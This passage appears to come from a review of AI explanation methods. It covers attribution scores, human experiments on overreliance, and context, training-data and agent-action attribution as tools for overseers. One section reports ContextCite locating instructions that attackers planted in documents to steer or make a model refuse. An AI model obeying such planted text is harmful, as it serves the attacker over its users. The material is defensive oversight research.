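Much recent work makes the scores faster to compute or more exact. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used a pre-trained network for tables to estimate what a model would predict from each subset of features, without retraining for each subset. This gave the best estimates in most cases and only marginally worse ones than the best method in the rest, in a fraction of the running time. For images, *ShapBPT* (2026) divides the picture into regions that follow its content. It scored higher than an older Shapley method given the same number of queries, in a test on 574 images that used an idealised linear model in place of a neural network.

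These are improvements in estimation. Even an exact Shapley value still depends on the baseline, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to both exact and approximate values.

Researchers increasingly test whether a method is faithful by building cases where they know the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues did this earlier on a small scale with simple models that used at most ten features for each prediction, and LIME recovered over 90% of those features. Lee and colleagues extended the idea to harder behaviour by building small neural networks by hand, each with one known quirk. In one network, a feature cancels another, just as a normal temperature stops being reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Their tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented an attribution method, a kind of error that readers cannot detect from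 a heat map.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues generated simple images, tables and time series in which they could remove a component cleanly and measure its true effect on the model. They tested nine widely used methods and found "significant limitations". This is discouraging because artificial data lack the correlations and clutter that make real data harder for these methods.

Scoring methods also have problems on real images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared maps of these scores for networks that detect malaria in pictures of blood cells. Grad-CAM marked broad regions, while integrated gradients and SHAP scored individual pixels. For one network, the pixel-level maps scattered high scores across the whole image instead of just the infected area, and the places where the two methods agreed looked like random specks.

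*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used attribution methods to score 116 features of a language model's internal activity, then altered each feature to measure its actual effect. In the simpler of two set-ups, where SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same results, their scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, with its direction. The weights of a linear classifier did better on direction, at 0.41. If the same weakness affects scores for ordinary inputs, as the results of Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, a loan officer should treat a coloured bar as a hint about which field to check, and should not rely on its colour to judge which way that field would move the decision.

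## Experiments on people shown explanations of predictions

In most experiments on explanations, participants work through a series of cases, such as loan applications or X-rays, and see an AI system's prediction for each. Some participants also see an explanation, usually highlights from feature attribution or a short written rationale for the prediction. The researchers know the right answers and include some wrong predictions, so they can compare how often people accept errors with and without an explanation.

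### Early results

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested researchers' hope that people would recognise an AI's wrong predictions from the faulty reasoning in its explanations. The study used AI systems about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw the AI's predictions did better than either people or the AI alone, a result called complementary performance. Adding explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

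In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) studied a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula, which only some of them could see. People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but no better at following the model when it was useful to do so. Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

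Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA. The clinicians saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and assessed three possible causes. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The researchers also tested models they had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

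This resembles the case of the CT tool that reacts to a technicians' marker. Heat maps that highlighted something irrelevant did little to restore the clinicians' accuracy in this experiment, although in principle they should show a doctor that the model is faulty.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and adding explanations made no significant difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), with only nine suitable studies, also found no significant benefit from explanations over predictions alone. Because these results are averages over many tasks, explanations could still work well in a few of them.

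### Answers that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) proposes a way to tell which tasks those are. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the prediction. Its main example is an AI that predicts whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws a path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. A path that does cross a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

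Most explanations don't let people verify the prediction. Coloured bars may show that a defendant's age and previous arrests raised a risk score, but nobody can confirm from them that the defendant will reoffend. Seeing the model's reasons can also mislead people, who may accept a wrong prediction because the reason is credible or reject a correct one because the reason is bad. Fok and Weld therefore consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision.

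They listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They attributed complementary performance to explanations in five: mazes, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. In three others, including both of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people achieved it with explanations but also with only predictions and confidence scores. People did not achieve it in the other 21, most of which used highlights or scores for input features.

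The list supports the argument but is not an independent test, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations and could have been influenced to call an explanation verifiable because it worked. A better test is their prediction about a maze with three exits, where a person has to decide which exit has the shortest path. They expect that drawing a path to the AI's chosen exit would not help, because the person would still have to work out the paths to the other two. Showing the shortest paths to all three exits should help, because the person could compare them.

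People who can tell exactly when an AI is wrong still need the skill to find the right answer themselves. In another of their examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see exactly when. Using this AI would raise Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Both reject every wrong answer, but Blake replaces half of them with another wrong answer, which gives him an error recovery rate of 50%.

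Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort and benefits of engaging with a task against those of simply relying on the AI. They tested this in five maze-solving experiments with 731 participants. Explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard enough that checking the AI's path took much less work than solving the maze. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to understand and how much money people could earn by being right.

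A simplified version of this reasoning is that a person will check an output if

p × d × L > c

Checking an output is worthwhile when pdL > c, where p is how likely the person thinks an error is, d is the chance that a check would catch it, L is the loss from missing it, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose an overseer expects one output in 20 to be wrong and would catch four errors out of five by checking. Checking is then worthwhile if L is more than 25 times c. An explanation that halves c makes checking worthwhile for errors half as harmful. But an explanation might instead be so convincing that the overseer expects only one error in 100, and L would then have to be more than 125 times c.

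Both accounts predict that explanations will help most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. The cost-benefit account adds that people may not bother to check even when they could.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues tested explanations on two very different tasks. Their participants were university students in scientific and technical subjects, who earned money for each right answer. The first task used Raven's matrices, grids of shapes with one panel missing. Participants had to work out the grid's rule and choose the missing panel from eight candidates.

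In the first study, 27 students solved up to 16 puzzles, each in three steps. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. For half of the session, the explanation was a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the other half, it was an occlusion heat map for DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles. Students read on the screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

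| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the prediction, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, students gave the right answer 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 27 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Students' initial confidence better predicted what they did. When the AI contradicted them, the least confident students adopted its answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident.

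In the second study, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. A student who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%, so human judgement added almost nothing under any form of support.

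The groups may have made different kinds of mistakes, though. Students who saw written explanations accepted 84.2% of correct predictions and recovered 16.2% of errors. Those who saw the model's probability for each candidate accepted 75.8% of correct predictions and recovered 37.5% of errors. Differences in recovery across the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). The results are also harder to compare because the written explanations came from Claude and the probabilities from DCNet. In addition, the researchers selected puzzles separately for each group to get the same number of errors, so some groups may have had errors that were easier to spot.

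The third study used LSAT questions instead, with 80 students in four groups and ChatGPT-5 as the AI. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the prediction | Correct predictions accepted | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
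| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points, and the people who read them were the only group more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. Greater trust alone could not have produced this gain, because about 16 of the points came from accepting more correct predictions and 8 from correcting more errors.

Still, these students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The evidence on recovery is less certain than that on accuracy, because the paper reports identical test statistics for both, possibly by mistake. Since every group saw the AI's predictions, the study cannot show how the students would have done without them.

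Fok and Weld's argument is consistent with the success on the LSAT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four answers, including those it did not choose. Readers could therefore compare the case for each answer, as with the paths to all three exits of a maze. They could also check a claim about a question by rereading it. The heat maps for the visual puzzles allowed neither, because they showed which areas influenced the network but not the rule connecting the shapes.

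The written explanations of the visual puzzles fit the argument less well. A person can check a rule such as "each row adds one shape" against the grid, yet these explanations did not improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues suggest this may be because turning words back into spatial patterns takes effort, which would fit the cost-benefit account. Another possible reason is that the explanations were poor. Claude had trouble counting shapes, so the researchers supplied the counts for some puzzles.

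Students did 17 points better with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with the experts'. Verifiability alone does not explain this difference, because the expert texts, which Bansal and colleagues had adapted from a study guide, were also short arguments in plain language. Cohen and colleagues could not isolate the cause because the tasks, the models and the quality of the explanations all varied across these studies.

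Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, report another result that fits poorly with the verifiability argument. Their 136 participants judged an AI's answers to questions about a passage of text. The right answer was always in the passage, so highlights should have made checking easy. Yet performance did not differ significantly between groups shown highlights chosen by people, highlights from attribution methods, texts by ChatGPT or no explanation. One possible reason is that people could read the passage themselves, so the highlights saved them little work.

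The participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with the explanations tended to do better. Integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, but the people who saw its highlights had the highest scores. Distrust was useful because the AI was wrong half the time, and it might do harm with a more accurate system. Even so, the result is a good reason not to choose an explanation by asking people which one they like.

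### Explanations that persuade

An explanation may change people's minds even if they cannot check it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to read short profiles and judge either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. The language model GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also saw explanations that were neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

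Accuracy did not change significantly as the explanations became more persuasive, although the researchers had expected it to fall. People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations, which used no special rhetoric, than when they saw none (p = .03). Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on reliance, perhaps because readers found them overdone. People also took much longer to decide after reading them.

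An exploratory analysis indicated that much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw no explanations could tell right predictions from wrong ones fairly well, and those who read explanations did so less well. This would explain why following a mostly accurate AI more often did not make people more accurate. The finding needs confirmation because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. GPT-4o was already an older model when they finished, but they compared its texts with those of newer models and did not expect a substantially different pattern.

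In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Adding rationales increased compliance but did not further improve decision quality.

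Evaluators agreed with recommendations more often when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across the criteria for judging ideas. Lane and colleagues suggest that evaluators used coherence as a shortcut for judging whether the recommendation was right. Language models can write a coherent case for a wrong answer, so this shortcut works poorly with them.

A later version of the study reached a less favourable conclusion about explanations. According to passages quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made evaluators particularly likely to follow advice to reject, including when an expert panel would have put the idea forward. The study treated the experts' opinion as correct, so an "error" was a disagreement with them and not a proven missed opportunity.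 If the experts were right, though, such errors would be hard to discover in practice, because a rejected project has little chance to prove its worth.

People can also fail to react when an explanation does not fit the prediction. In *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The AI's advice was always correct, but one group received wrong explanations, such as ones that described Art Deco features as signs of Art Nouveau. Participants could check the explanations against a guide to the three styles at any time.

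| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with an incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While people had the AI's help, they were significantly less accurate with incorrect explanations than with correct ones, but not significantly less accurate than with no explanation. So most people still took the advice, which did no harm here because the advice was right. Tolerating incorrect explanations would be dangerous in an overseer, because a mismatch between an answer and its explanation is one of the few signs of a fault that an overseer can see.

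Incorrect explanations may also have a lasting effect, as the last column shows. When people later classified new buildings alone, those who had seen incorrect explanations did worse than those who had seen correct ones, though the evidence is weak (p = .085). A language model also scored the incorrect-explanation group's descriptions of the three styles lower than those of people who had seen only the advice. If the effect is real, an overseer who learns from faulty explanations could gradually become a worse judge of the system's output.

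### How closely people read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare explanation formats but found that many participants hardly looked at the explanations. In the experiment, 283 people predicted whether university students would complete their studies or drop out. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction and decided again. Depending on their group, they saw either no explanation or the same kind of feature scores presented as highlights, a bar chart or text.

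In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong option, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. They were not necessarily careless about the whole task, since the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Throughout the experiment, people took about half as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with them.

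This behaviour makes sense on the cost-benefit account, because agreement suggests that an error is unlikely. But it also means people can miss mistakes they share with the AI. The explanation might be the only thing on the screen that could reveal such a mistake, and people are least inclined to read it when they agree with the AI.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could to some extent tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, roughly what they would have achieved by accepting every prediction, since the AI was right about 73% of the time.

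The format of the explanation affected how often people switched to the AI's answer, even though the content was the same. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text and 4.9 times as high with bar charts as with no explanation, although the margins of error were wide. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read the text explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them judge the answer. People with experience of AI judged better, switching 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, but they rejected about half of the corrections that would have helped them.

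Reading an explanation closely can also distract people from what they are meant to assess. In the eye-tracking experiment in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people assessed AI recommendations about nurses' shift plans. They welcomed the explanations, and those who found the system easier to understand also trusted it more. But explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted recommendations or how confident they were. They looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to assess, and the researchers concluded that the explanations had replaced independent checking. A radiologist who studies a heat map at the expense of the scan would face the same problem.

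Some people avoid explanations because they would rather not know what they reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders who saw an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when the explanations seemed purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Loan officers whose pay depends on repayment might therefore have a reason to ignore the explanations they are given.

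### Where explanations have helped

In another positive result, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) reported that explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival. Mushrooms are a promising case for the verifiability argument because an explanation can point to a visible feature that people can check on the mushroom itself.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations so that they could control the size and direction of the bias. Real explanations may describe a model's bias less reliably, given the limits of attribution scores.

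In an earlier study of fairness, *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), people identified someone's occupation from a short biography with the help of an AI, and had to infer any bias from the words its explanations highlighted. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted words related to gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the job, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business. However, these overrides were no more accurate than the others, so the highlights made people suspicious of the model without showing them which of its predictions were wrong.

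Explanations may help more when the overseer knows something the model does not. In a second experiment, Chan found that explanations improved decisions when they complemented information only the participant had. A loan officer might know, for example, that an applicant has just paid off a debt that the model still counts. If an explanation showed how much the debt lowered the score, the officer would know that the prediction needs correcting. Chan's participants undervalued even these complementary explanations, because they did not think through how the explanations would combine with what they already knew.

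## Tracing a language model's answer to the text it used

People often give a language model documents to work from. For example, a radiologist might supply a patient's notes and the hospital's guidelines to get a draft report. Context attribution looks for the parts of the supplied text, called the context, that led the model to write a particular statement. It is a form of contributive attribution, so it can identify a passage that led to the statement but does not support it.

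### Removing sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for this that builds on LIME and SHAP. It treats the context as a list of sources, usually sentences, and has five steps:

1. Let the model answer with the full context, and choose a statement from the answer.
2. Remove a random subset of the sources, giving each a 50% chance of staying.
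3. Measure the probability that the model would write exactly the same statement from what remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sources were present. Its weights are the scores.

In symbols, the fitted model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the statement, vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if not, and wᵢ is that source's score. The left-hand side is the logit of p, which converts probabilities to an unbounded scale that a sum can fit more easily. Each removal is called a context ablation.

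The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This works well because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which also means that an accurate fit can require fewer ablations than there are sources. In one case, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 ablations were enough for an accurate fit. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both had about the same effect as adding together the effects of removing each one separately. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

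### When two sentences state the same fact

A simpler method is to remove one sentence at a time, but like occlusion, it fails when the context repeats information. Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact, and the model writes the statement with probability 0.9 if it has at least one of them and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing only A or only B leaves the probability at 0.9, so the method finds no effect for either sentence.

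| Sentences present | Probability | Logit | Logit from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| A only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| B only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

When the answer depends on having at least one of sentences A and B, removing one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero. Random subsets reveal the dependence because some leave out both sentences. Adding A raises the logit by 4.4 when B is absent and by 0 when B is present. A linear fit to all four subsets of A and B gives each sentence the average, 2.2, before LASSO's penalty lowers it slightly.

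These scores show that both sentences matter, but not that either would be enough on its own. The fit predicts that removing one sentence would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.75, but the actual probability would stay at 0.9.

More copies make the problem worse. If five sentences state the fact, each one makes a difference only when the other four are absent, which happens in one case out of 16. Its average score is 4.4 / 16, or about 0.3. Only one subset in 32 leaves out all five sentences, so 32 random ablations have about a one-in-three chance of including no such subset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their linear model to struggle when many sources contain the same information. They suggest checking the linear model's predictions on a few ablations left out of the fit.

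Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. If a text mentions John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite with two measures. The top-k log-probability drop shows what happens when the k highest-scoring sources are all missing:

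drop = ln p(statement, full context) − ln p(statement, context without the top k)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the drop in log-probability is ln 4, or about 1.4. A larger drop means the method found more influential sources.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores of all the sources. Software removes random sets of sources and adds up the scores of those that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these totals and the probabilities that the model actually gives the statement when it has only the remaining sources. An LDS of 1 means that the totals rank the remaining sets in the same order as the probabilities do.

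The tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news articles to summarise. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives, including removing one source at a time and choosing the sources closest in meaning to the statement.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured ContextCite's LDS on the same datasets with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and got 0.97, 0.87 and 0.94. They point out that the LDS favours ContextCite because the method's scores are both fitted to and tested on random removals of text. When they measured whether the top-scoring passages were necessary and sufficient for a correct answer, TracLLM, a method designed for long contexts, did best in seven of nine comparisons. ContextCite's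 high LDS is still good evidence that its scores predict how removing text affects the model's wording.

### What an overseer can learn from the scores

Suppose the draft report says the patient needs a second scan within six hours. The highest-scoring sentence in the guidelines recommends this for patients who take blood thinners, but this patient doesn't take any. An overseer who reads the sentence can see the error and how it arose. A search for supporting text might have found nothing, because the guidelines don't support the statement for this patient.

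High scores can also expose instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document to control the answer. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first 90 times. It did so for 90% and 85% of attacks in two small tests on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. In another case, the researchers planted text in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. This was right, since the model also refused when the planted text was absent.

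A statement is harder to interpret when no passage scores high. The model may have made it up or learned it in training, or the context may repeat the fact many times. The statement may also follow from something earlier in the answer. For example, a model might take a man's birth year from the context and then write his age in the next sentence. The age may get no source because the birth year is already in the answer.

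*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this last problem by tracing influence from the context to earlier parts of the answer, and from there to later parts. According to *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), the same attribution method produces different maps depending on whether the model's own earlier text counts as an input. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the map on the screen treats that text as an input.

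Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution scores can show that a model already knew something. They trained models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked them multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from those documents and three from documents the models had never seen. The researchers used scores from four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to guess which passages were familiar. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

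None of the four methods is designed to identify familiar text, so this is a demanding test. A low score for a familiar fact is correct under the definition of contributive attribution, because the model would have written the statement without the passage. But an overseer who sees a low score can't tell whether the passage is irrelevant or supports a statement the model would have written without it.

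The scores can still narrow down what to read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to judge its own answers to 2,000 questions. The model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when given only the top-scoring sources than when given the whole context. People might benefit too, but the researchers did not test this.

### A cheaper method that uses attention

With 32 ablations, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. The ablations can run in parallel, and the same set works for every statement in the answer, but this is still a lot of compute for a tool that people use all day.

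A model's attention weights can also indicate which text it used, and they take less computation to obtain. As a language model writes each word, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier words. These weights determine how much information each head takes from each word. In the ContextCite tests, averaging the weights over all the heads worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B, but poorly for Phi-3-mini. An average can fail partly because heads have different functions. When a model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head gave high weights to the three distances in the text, while others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words.

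Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, computes

score of source s = Σ θₕ Aₕ(s)

Aₕ(s) is the attention weight that head h gives to source s while the model writes the statement, and θₕ is the learned coefficient for that head. The researchers choose the coefficients that best predict the effects of ablations on 2,000 training examples. At 32 ablations per example, this takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Tracing a new answer then requires no ablations and takes less than half as long as a single run. Including training, the method uses less total computation than performing 32 ablations for every answer after about 2,000 answers.

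AT2 did about as well on both the log-probability drop and the LDS as separate fits that used many ablations for each answer. It also beat average attention and a method based on gradients. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand, so a provider might not need to retrain them for each use. The tests covered three small models, and the results may not carry over to the much larger models in commercial products. AT2 also learns from the effects of removing text, so it should have the same difficulty with facts the model learned in training.

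Users may also lack the access these tools require. AT2 needs the model's attention weights, and ContextCite needs the probability the model assigns to a chosen statement. A hospital whose software returns only text has neither, so it would have to rely on the provider to run these methods.

### Looking for the source in the training data

If a statement comes from the model's training, its source is somewhere in the training data. The most direct way to test whether a document contributed would be to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

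influence of document z on statement y ≈ ∇ln p(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ln p(z)

Each gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which to change the model's weights to make a text more likely. If the gradients for y and z point in similar directions, training on z probably made y more likely too. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how far the weights can move without making the model worse on the rest of its data.

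Influence functions estimate which training text caused an answer, as contributive attribution requires. But they need too much computation for training data with trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), as Liu, Blanton and colleagues explain in *OLMoTrace* (2025). Their system, OLMoTrace, instead searches all the training data of the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models for text that matches the model's answer. For the largest model, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

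The search is fast because an index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. For each point in an answer, the software can then find the longest exact match with a single lookup. It keeps the longest matches with the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. On average, this took about 4.5 seconds for an answer of 458 tokens.

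In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found documents with the same words, and the user could follow a link to the original web page to check the claim. However, Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer or that the answer is true. The model may have learned the fact from a page that worded it differently, and the matching page may be wrong.

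Exact matching can also miss the true source. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming variables in code breaks the long matches that OLMoTrace depends on. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than another method did. It also requires the full training data, which most companies keep private.

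### Agents that gather their own sources

An AI agent collects much of its context as it works, by running searches, using tools and retrieving stored notes. An overseer may need to know which of many earlier steps led to a particular action, such as a refund. The method in Qian, Wang and colleagues' *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) gives the model the history one step at a time and measures how much each step raises the probability of the action:

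gain of step i = ln p(action, given steps 1 to i) − ln p(action, given steps 1 to i − 1)

It then looks for the most influential sentences within the highest-scoring steps. In one of the eight test cases, a financial assistant instructed to encourage frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to an earlier message in which the user said they had ignored the assistant's advice, bought an expensive laptop and come out ahead.

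These scores depend on the order of the steps. If two steps contain the same fact, as sentences A and B did, the first gets all the credit and the second gets none.

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this method on more than 1,300 recorded agent runs, some dozens of steps long. Overall, it ranked the annotated main cause first in 36.9% of cases. The figure was 62.1% for ordinary actions, 34.1% for unsafe actions and 15.4% for refusals. Removing one step at a time worked less well for ordinary actions, at 37.2%, but found the main cause of about 60% of unsafe actions in the two largest groups. An overseer investigating an unsafe action would therefore do better to remove steps, although this would still often point to the wrong step. Some of the misses may be mistakes in the annotations, which a language model helped produce and people reviewed.

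Different parts of an action may also come from different sources. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain the decision to cancel, but the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the overseer ask about one part at a time, such as where the number came from. Small open models search the recorded history for the source, so the overseer needs no access to the agent's own model. Each small model needs two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 to 64 forward passes for methods that remove text.

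A system combining three of these models found the annotated source in 64.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models in the comparison, found it in 60.4%. The comparison left out stronger models such as GPT-5.6, which the researchers used to help write the annotations.

Because other models do the tracing, Liu and colleagues say the result describes the visible history, not what caused the action inside the agent's model. The trace can help an overseer find where a wrong account number entered the record, but it can't rule out that something the agent's model learned in training also influenced the action.

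## Whether citations exist, support the claim and were used

Methods that trace an answer back to the text it came from need extra computation and often access that users do not have. Most products instead show citations, which are numbers or links that point from a statement to a source. A citation implies that the statement came from the source, but whether it did depends partly on how the citation got into the answer.

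### How citations get into an answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe several routes:

- **From memory.** The model writes the answer and the reference without looking anything up.
- **Added afterwards.** The model writes an answer, and the software then searches for documents that support it. Some systems also give the model documents to read first, but still find the citations in a separate search at the end.
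- **Written with the answer.** The software retrieves documents, and the model writes the citations as it answers from them.

A citation added after the answer is finished cannot show how the model arrived at that answer, because the search for the citation had not yet begun. A citation written with the answer may show this, but is not guaranteed to.

In many systems that retrieve documents before answering, the software numbers the documents, the model cites them by number, and the software turns each number into a link. The model can pick the wrong number, but it cannot invent an address. In other systems, the model writes the address itself and can invent one that doesn't exist.

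Users may not know whether a model searched the web to produce a given answer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models that could choose whether to search. GPT-5.3 searched on 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

### Existence, support and use

One can check whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the model relied on it. The second check corresponds to corroborative attribution, and the third to contributive attribution.

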